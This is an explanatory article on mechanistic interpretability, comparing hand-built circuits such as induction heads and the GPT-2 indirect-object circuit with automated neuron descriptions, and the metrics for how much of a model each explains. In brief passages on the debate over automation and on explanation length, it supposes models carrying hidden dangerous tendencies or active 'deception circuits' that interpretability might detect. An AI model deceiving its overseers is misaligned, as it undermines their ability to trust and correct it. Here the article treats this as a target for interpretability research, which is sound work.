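# Hand-built circuits and automated description: how much of a language model each explains

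## What are hand-built circuits and automated descriptions?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a trained model computes, change some of them, and try to work out what each part of the model does. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the procedures the model learns, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out how it works.

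Some researchers try to explain a language model by picking one behavior and tracing, largely by hand, the few components that produce it. Others have AI systems write short English descriptions of what the model's parts respond to, often for every part in the model. Researchers disagree about how much of a model either approach has explained, and about which approach safety work needs more.

### How a transformer produces text

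Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*.

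Each layer has two parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, though never from a later word to an earlier one. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head can move information from "Colosseum" to the final "of". GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, or 144 in all. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and passes it through a simple function, which in the original design turns negative results into zero. If the result isn't zero, the neuron "fires", adding its own fixed pattern of numbers to the activation, scaled by how strongly it fired. Technical papers call a layer's block of neurons an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

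Heads and neurons don't overwrite what is already there. They add to it, so the activation at any layer is a running sum:

activation after layer *n* = the token's starting numbers + everything the heads added in layers 1 to *n* + everything the neurons added in layers 1 to *n*

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, treat the additive form as central to the whole enterprise, because it lets a researcher split a result into the contributions of individual components. (The split is slightly approximate, since models also rescale the numbers between layers.)

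After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token. It then appends that token to the text and runs again, so a chatbot needs many runs to write a paragraph.

### Why neurons are hard to read

The most obvious way to explain a language model is to go through its neurons one by one and note what makes each fire. This sometimes works. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected earlier kinds of network by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

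Many neurons can instead fire strongly on several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, and changing such a neuron's value disturbs the model's handling of all of them. Under the usual explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, a model uses far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so it represents them as overlapping patterns. Two patterns can share most of their neurons and still interfere very little if they point in nearly perpendicular directions in the space of possible activations. Barez and colleagues caution that this is a hypothesis, and cite work showing that neurons can take on several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

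If concepts do lie along directions that cut across many neurons, researchers need to look for those directions. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that stands for one concept. Under the survey's definition, its strength must predict when the concept is present, and turning it up or down must change the model's behavior accordingly. The second requirement is easy to forget, but a pattern that meets only the first may be one the model never uses.

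A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding features without knowing in advance which ones to look for. Researchers train it, on activations from one place in the model, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, typically several times longer than the activation itself. Write *x* for the activation, *x̂* for the rebuilt version and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on for the strengths of the features. Training then minimizes

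‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term pushes most strengths to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Training produces a set of unlabeled directions, so a person or an AI system still has to look at the texts that activate each one and guess its meaning. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. They also describe a feature for words starting with "S" that fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They advise treating an SAE's features as one workable decomposition of the activations among other possible ones.

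A *transcoder* is a close relative with a different training target. An SAE takes an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder takes what goes *into* a block of neurons and tries to produce what comes *out*, again using only a few active features, so it can stand in for the block. This matters for tracing cause and effect. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to switch on some later feature. With SAEs, a researcher can confirm the link on one sentence but can't tell whether English surnames would have done just as well, because the neurons in between respond differently to every input. With transcoders, the direct influence of feature A on a later feature B at the same token splits neatly:

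influence = (how strongly A is active on this token) × (how well A's output direction lines up with B's input direction)

The right-hand factor depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input. A similar calculation gives a feature's response to each token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which made its meaning fairly clear before anyone had looked at any sentences. Transcoder features also seem about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. But a transcoder only approximates the neurons it replaces, and any explanation built on it leaves out whatever it gets wrong.

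### Ablation and patching

Looking at activations shows what information is present, but researchers have to change them to learn what the model uses. The blunt way is *ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual value being there. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and random names. This removes the information about which name an attention head is passing on but preserves the fact that it is passing on a name.

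Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations carry many facts at once, including that the sentence is English, that it states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component may damage any of these, and the experimenter won't know which. *Activation patching* is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation with the saved one from the same place. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that one activation was enough to carry the landmark's identity. Whatever the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays the same. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues,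 copying a single activation at layer 20, from the position of "Tower" in one prompt into the other prompt, flipped the answer. A real study repeats this across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of model components and connections that together carry out one behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how the experiments fit together. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then fires on the combination and raises the score of "Prize", and no other part of the model contributes.

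An experimenter who doesn't know this might start from the working prompt and patch in values from random words, one component at a time. Patching the head, the neuron or either input word breaks the answer, so all of them are necessary. The experimenter could also start from random words and patch in values from the working prompt. Then only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because its output already reflects everything upstream. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Someone who ran only this second experiment would report a circuit of one neuron. Both experiments are sound, but they give different circuits for the same behavior, so the circuit size a paper reports can depend on which one it used.

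Real circuits are messier. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This circuit is *hand-built*, meaning researchers found and explained it mainly through their own experiments and reasoning. Researchers have since automated parts of the search.

### Automated descriptions

An *automated description* is an AI-written statement, in ordinary language, of what a model component or an activation represents or does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produced descriptions for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

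Their procedure, which automates the description of 458,752 neurons, starts by running a lot of text through the model and collecting the excerpts on which a given neuron fires most strongly. An explainer model receives 10 to 20 of these, with the relevant tokens marked, and proposes several descriptions. Another model then uses each description alone to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on new text, and the procedure keeps the description that gives the best predictions. For one neuron, the excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian message about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate description was about technical information and official documentation, but the procedure chose one about word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", along with a Cyrillic counterpart.

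An automated description usually covers only when a neuron fires. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released the GPT-2 descriptions. It gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods, whose description would be the same whether the neuron signals that a capital letter comes next or counts sentences.

Suppose a neuron's automated description is "fires on words inside quotation marks", and this is accurate. A circuit account would also cover what makes the neuron fire and what its output does. For example, an earlier attention head might look back for an opening quotation mark and pass a signal to each word that follows. The neuron fires on that signal, and its output raises the score of a closing quotation mark whenever a sentence ends. Experiments can test each of these claims. Ablating the head should stop the neuron from firing inside quotations. Patching the neuron's value from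 a quoted sentence into an unquoted one should make a closing quotation mark more likely, even though there is no opening one. Neither result can be predicted from the description, which would also fit a neuron that fires on the same words but makes the text more conversational. However, the description costs only a few cents, and the same procedure can describe every other neuron in the model, while the circuit account takes a researcher's time and covers one neuron in one role.

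### The dispute

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, has worked on both approaches. He is the last author of the November 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. Its circuit became a standard example in the field, and its task is still used as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In October 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI-driven tools for understanding AI systems. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile on a Singapore government site, lists him as the lab's co-founder and CEO. Both founders co-authored the Llama descriptions, which were among the lab's first releases, and in their founders' letter they object that current methods rely too heavily on manual labor.

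The main argument for automation is the size of today's models. Barez and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect features and circuits by hand in models this large, and a dangerous tendency could sit in any part that nobody examined. The counterargument is that labeling every neuron may still leave that tendency unexplained. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its descriptions captured only a correlation between text and a neuron's firing, and that even a high-scoring description might therefore fail on unfamiliar text. This matters because safety researchers most want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for, but much of it is about how much of a model each approach explains, which depends heavily on what one counts.

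## What does it mean to explain a share of a model?

The percentage of a model that has been explained means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues cover every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B but none of its attention heads. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found includes 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, but it explains only how those heads help complete one kind of sentence.

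Researchers have measured the share of a model explained against at least five totals: the behaviors the model shows, its components, the variation in its activations, its skill at predicting text, and the causal steps between input and output. An explanation can score above 90% on one measure and close to zero on another. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, and Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating explanations in 2026.

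### Behaviors

To score a circuit, a researcher first needs a number *m* for the strength of the behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, study subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", their *m* is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", averaged over many such sentences. They measure *m* in the intact model, then use averages to ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit alone, or everything at once. This gives two ratios:

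faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* in the intact model − *m* with everything ablated)

completeness = (*m* with only the circuit ablated − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* in the intact model − *m* with everything ablated)

Faithfulness is the share of the behavior that remains when the circuit works alone, and completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model scores 0, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the model without the circuit scores 1.0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9, and its completeness is 0.25 because the rest of the model can produce a quarter of the behavior without it.

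Wang and colleagues used a stricter notion of completeness. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains that they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. This can reveal backup heads, which become active only when a main head is missing. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they could test only a sample, including some subsets that a search procedure chose to maximize the mismatch.

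Faithfulness also depends on how the experimenter ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the same GPT-2 circuit's score fell when activations from other prompts replaced the average activations. The score also depended on whether the experimenter ablated heads or the connections between them. Some setups can give scores above 100% or below 0%. A circuit can score above 100% if the parts of the model outside it normally suppress the behavior. Averaging *m* across sentences also hides some failures. If *m* is 4 on every sentence in the intact model, and the circuit alone gives 8 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half, the circuit counts as perfectly faithful.

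The larger problem is that one task represents very little of the model's work. Suppose a circuit is 90% faithful on a task that makes up 0.01% of text, or one token in 10,000 (these numbers are invented too). Very roughly, it accounts for 0.009% of what the model does. Researchers would need about 10,000 circuits like it to cover everything, or fewer if the circuits share parts. Nobody has a full list of a model's behaviors, so the total used to calculate that share is also a guess.

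### Components

Components are easy to count because a model has a known number of neurons and attention heads, but a simple count treats them all as equally important. It also treats each one as fully explained once it has a label, even if a neuron fires on several unrelated concepts and the label describes only one of them.

The share of components that matters also depends on what the model is doing. Arora and colleagues got near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on one narrow behavior with about 200 neurons, at most 0.04% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each token that Mistral-7B generates, *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) counts the connections between components needed to reproduce the output within a set error. The count varies from token to token.

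The share explained also depends on how closely the explanation must match the model's output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of components, mostly in early layers, is enough to recover a model's most likely tokens. Recovering the rest of its predictions takes much denser computation in later layers. A small circuit may therefore produce the right answer while most of the model's computation happens outside it.

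### Activation variance

Another approach is to ask how well an explanation allows someone to rebuild the model's activations. The usual measure is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *μ*‖²)

As in the SAE formula, *x* is an activation and *x̂* is its rebuilt version, while *μ* is the average activation. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this formula to score SAEs. It compares the explanation's squared error with the squared error from guessing the average every time. An FVE of 0.8 means the explanation's error is a fifth of the error from guessing the average. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an explanation that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score. FVE takes little compute for any method that rebuilds activations, and researchers also use it for activation readers, which are language models trained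 to describe another model's activations in words.

A high FVE doesn't guarantee that anyone has learned anything about the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct them all perfectly but reveal no structure. A low FVE is ambiguous too, since part of the variation may be noise.

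FVE also weights the numbers in an activation by how much they vary, which may have little to do with how much the model uses them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only a small selection of the neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on their output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though its FVE was much lower. Adding more terms to the reconstruction raised FVE without bringing the predictions any closer. This means some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to what the model predicts.

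### Predictive performance

If predictions are what matters, one can measure them directly. A language model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20. Researchers replace part of the model with whatever the explanation predicts for that part, and see how far the loss rises:

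loss recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the explanation in its place) / (loss with the part ablated − loss of the intact model)

Loss recovered is the share of the increase in loss from ablation that the explanation reverses. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 7.0 and the explanation brings it back down to 3.4. That reverses 3.6 of the 4.0 points, so the loss recovered is 90%.

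A much weaker model, trained with only 5% of the computing power, might also have a loss of 3.4. In that case, the 90% explanation leaves a model that predicts text no better than the weaker one. The percentage is high mainly because ablation raised the loss so much. If ablation had raised it to 11.0, the same explanation would have scored 95% without being any better.

The *compute-equivalent* measure replaces the ablated model with a more useful yardstick:

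compute recovered = (training compute a model needs to reach the explanation's loss) / (training compute of the intact model)

In the invented example this is 5%. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly near the end, so training to a slightly higher loss can take only a small fraction of the compute.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported the measure for GPT-4 in June 2024. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer and ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to setting the activations to zero, but its compute-equivalent figure was only 10%. GPT-4 is out of date, but the gap between the two figures is still a strong reason to distrust a high loss-recovered score.

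Few researchers have reported compute-equivalent figures since. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, knew of only the OpenAI result when they published their own. Their method splits a model's weights into simple pieces and estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. They applied it to a small model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71. The resulting decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs 205 of them per token on average.

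| What they left switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only, under several definitions of "needed" | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The 82% mostly confirms that the pieces add up to the original model. The figures at the bottom are the right comparison for OpenAI's 10%, because they test whether a few pieces per token are enough. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly the whole model, which is much harder than replacing one layer as OpenAI did, but their model is tiny. They also caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

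Neither result required anyone to say what the features or pieces mean. An explanation in words would have to predict how strongly each one activates, and would probably recover less.

### The 2023 argument over performance explained

The idea of judging explanations by training compute had come up six months before the OpenAI paper, in an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that existing explanations recovered far too little performance. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic.

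They began with *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Shlegeris guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads. Nanda thought this was much too low and asked what would happen to the loss if a program that did strict induction replaced the heads. Shlegeris then estimated that this would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the loss, and Greenblatt said this fitted his group's experiments. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model would otherwise repeat. Restricting the head to roughly this job preserved 77% of its effect on loss, but restricting it to a more specific account of the job preserved only 30 to 40%.

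Shlegeris objected that an explanation could recover most of GPT-4's performance without explaining anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Measured from an ablated baseline, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. Greenblatt estimated that recovering less than 98%, relative to a baseline that uses only simple word frequencies, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. He therefore wanted explanations of large models to recover about 99%, and proposed placing their loss on a curve of training compute.

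Nanda called this a compelling point, but he doubted that anyone needed 99%. He argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that an explanation might cover some of these while losing performance elsewhere. Greenblatt had already granted that this could happen, but he objected that you can't tell from the percentage whether it has.

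They also disagreed about what the lost performance means. Nanda suspected that some of it comes from clumsy ablations, which put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Shlegeris saw no reason to think so, and took the loss as a sign that the explanation was wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model, or adding a fitted linear correction to the explanation, before measuring performance.

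The Gemma experiment described above later did almost exactly this. Without the correction, the selected neurons matched the model's predictions poorly. This partly supports Nanda's suspicion, although a trained correction might also supply something the explanation lacked. Greenblatt and Shlegeris look right on the main point, since the gap between the two scores for OpenAI's SAE is the kind they warned about.

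Shlegeris also suggested a harder test. Researchers would pick a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, explain what the large model does, and use the explanation to raise the small model's performance 80% of the way to the large model's. The explanation would get credit only for capturing what the large model does better. Both he and Greenblatt expected any attempt to fail.

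### Causal steps

An explanation could recover all of a model's performance and still describe the wrong process. In a comment on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq gave the example of a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into 50 numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers specify. An SAE trained on the second half might well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant". But the second half never uses the concept of a giraffe. Given the right 50 numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

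Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that he and his collaborators had trained SAEs on a small language model after randomizing its weights, and that most of the resulting features had no visible pattern. SAEs trained on the real model gave much better-looking features, so SAEs must be picking up more than the structure of the text. However, this doesn't show that the model computes with the features an SAE finds.

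To settle that, researchers have to follow the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, builds a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of the neurons, then graphs the steps that lead from one prompt to the output. Coverage can then mean the share of the influence on the output that passes through features someone understands. The rest passes through features nobody can interpret or through the transcoders' errors. This measure comes closer than the others to what most people mean by explaining how a model works, but it is also the narrowest, since each graph covers only one prompt. A graph of the replacement model also may not match what the original does.

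Bushnaq and colleagues test causal claims differently. They reason that if a piece of the model plays no part in handling a token, it should be possible to remove it along with any combination of other unneeded pieces. They ran an automated search for the most damaging combination and measured the result by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. After 20 search steps the divergence was 0.83, and the model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions bore no resemblance to the original model's. These results suggest that some pieces their method marks as unneeded still matter in combination, though the researchers don't think a good explanation has to survive every such attack.

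### How long would a complete explanation be?

Even a perfect explanation might be too long for anyone to read. Greenblatt argued this in an April 2024 comment on Lee Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda built around SAEs. He saw good reasons to think that a full explanation of a network's behavior can't be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model would then need a "model manual" of about the same size, or some 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual a hundredfold, but it would still fill 100,000 books.

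Another commenter agreed, and pointed out that a shorter description is easy to get at a higher loss, by training a smaller model. Sharkey replied that the description should cover what the network does across a whole dataset. That behavior is a much larger object than the network, so a description could be longer than the network and still compress the behavior, provided that the same parts recur on different inputs. The two didn't agree on how to measure the length of such a description.

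Greenblatt himself suggested a way around the problem, which is to write each passage of the manual only when someone asks for it. Sharkey also expected AI systems to do most of the work, and he thought the necessary coverage would depend on the purpose. Detecting when a model's deception circuits are active might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while other uses might require explaining nearly all of it. Greenblatt agreed that handing the work to AI was a reasonable plan, but he bet that mild changes to SAEs wouldn't produce short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. Two years later, Bushnaq, Sharkey and their colleagues reached 8 to 12% with a different method on a very small model, which gives little reason to think he will lose the bet.

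Explanations on request solve the problem of length, because nobody has to read 100,000 books to get one answer. However, they make coverage harder to measure. A researcher can check a sample of the answers, but those answers cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. Sharkey's 0.0001% presents a similar difficulty, because an auditor would first have to find the right 0.0001%.

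## How much of a model have hand-built circuits explained?

The best hand-built circuits explain most of one narrow behavior in a small model. Barez and colleagues recount three early results that helped bring circuit research to language models. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, but researchers disagree about how much of the models' behavior they produce. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is far more detailed, but it covers only one type of sentence. Researchers have explained the modular-addition network almost completely, but that network can only add.

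### The induction algorithm

If a text mentions the name "Dursley" twice and a model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" after the second "urs", because "ley" followed the first.

An attention head chooses where to get its information by matching. It computes a *query* from the activation at the current position and a *key* from the activation at each position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys fit the query, and the information it copies from them is the *value*. Induction takes two heads in different layers, because the starting numbers for "ley" hold no trace of the token before it:

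1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now records that "urs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" looks for a position with that record, and finds the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

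The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on gibberish. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this property to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They showed a model a random sequence of tokens twice, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score.

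The Anthropic team suspected that these heads do much more than copy names. Language models predict the later parts of a text better than the beginning because they can use the earlier text. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models.

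"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early on, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't link two heads to form an induction head, showed no such jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models made the jump too. In small models without neuron layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

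The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of their training to show that the two changes coincided. They did find suggestive examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples in a made-up labeling task. They graded the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for the smallest models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. They also suggested a rival explanation, that other kinds of multi-layer mechanism might form during the same period of training.

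### Redwood's test of the induction explanation

Even in a tiny model, the textbook account leaves out a lot. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a demanding way to test such accounts. The researcher states which information each part of the model uses, and the procedure replaces everything else with values from other, randomly chosen texts. It also swaps values that are equivalent under the account. For example, if a head supposedly checks only whether two tokens match, its output on one text should be interchangeable with its output on any other text where they match. If the account is correct, the model should perform just as well with all these swaps made at once.

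Redwood preferred to replace a component's values with values from a random text, rather than with the zeros or averages used in ordinary ablation. Ordinary ablation tests whether the model can do without the component, and may put the model into a state that never occurs in practice. Researchers usually want to test the narrower claim that the component carries no information relevant to the task. Values from a random text are normal inputs for the rest of the model but have no connection to the right answer.

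The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied causal scrubbing to a model with two layers of eight heads each and no neurons. Two heads in the second layer did induction. The researchers used only contexts that ended in tokens where induction tends to help. Feeding the two heads a random text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of that 0.053 difference each version of the explanation recovered.

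| Version of the explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

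The textbook account recovered only 35%. Its description of the value was nearly right, but the query depended on much more than the current token. For instance, some first-layer heads transform a token's representation before the induction heads use it. The induction heads also seem to respond more strongly when two or three tokens in a row match, which makes sense because a longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating.

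The version that scored 91% did so by claiming less. It leaves four heads to do whatever they normally do, so it explains little about how they work. The researchers preferred the last version, which scores lower but makes a specific claim about three of those heads. Some of the people who wrote the original induction paper had guessed the 35% roughly right before they saw it, so they evidently regarded the simple algorithm as a sketch.

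### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" more commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. The model can't answer by literal copying, because the eleventh word's opposite isn't in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Jacob Steinhardt also co-founded Transluce.

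Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy. But many heads score fairly high on both measures, so some of the damage could have come from losing function vectors. They therefore repeated the ablation but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly.

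The order reversed on Anthropic's measure, which is the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues may have been largely right about the quantity they measured, but that quantity doesn't track how well a model learns a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, but they found none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

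Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to learn from the prompt. Ablating the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. This control can't rule out that some of the ablated induction heads also carried function vectors, but the task is much closer to pure pattern repetition than finding a word's opposite is. The evidence suggests that models rely heavily on induction heads when a text repeats itself, but that large models rely little on pure induction heads when learning a new task from examples.

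### One sentence through the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a much smaller target in far more detail. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One can do this by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. The researchers found that the model does something close to this, using 26 attention heads in seven classes.

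They worked backward from the output with a technique called *path patching*. It replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, but lets the change reach only one chosen destination. All the other heads keep their original values. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effects through other heads. Once they had found the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that steer those, and so on back to the start of the sentence. In the order in which the model computes them, the classes are:

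| Class | Heads | Active at | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Find "went" through that record, and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
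| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Mostly stay in reserve, and copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it was. The model's score for "Mary" was normally 3.55 higher than its score for "John". When the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with the two names in swapped positions, the score for "John" was 0.99 higher. When they instead used outputs from sentences with the same positions but random names, the score for "Mary" was still 2.45 higher.

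The induction heads are the kind Olsson and colleagues described, and they behave as expected on repeated gibberish. In this circuit, though, they produce a pointer to the first "John" instead of copying "went" to the output. The label "induction heads" is therefore correct but doesn't fully describe what they do here.

### How well the circuit holds up

The circuit's faithfulness is 87%, measured by the lead of "Mary" over "John", although the experiment ablated only attention heads, not neurons. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The team suspects that this redundancy comes from *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network.

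The researchers' stricter completeness test removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compared how well each did the task. The two stayed close when the test removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that widened the gap to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common. So the explanation leaves out something in the model that can do part of the task.

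The researchers also built a simpler circuit with half as many heads, leaving out all the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse than the 26-head one when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, a weakness that measuring faithfulness alone wouldn't have shown.

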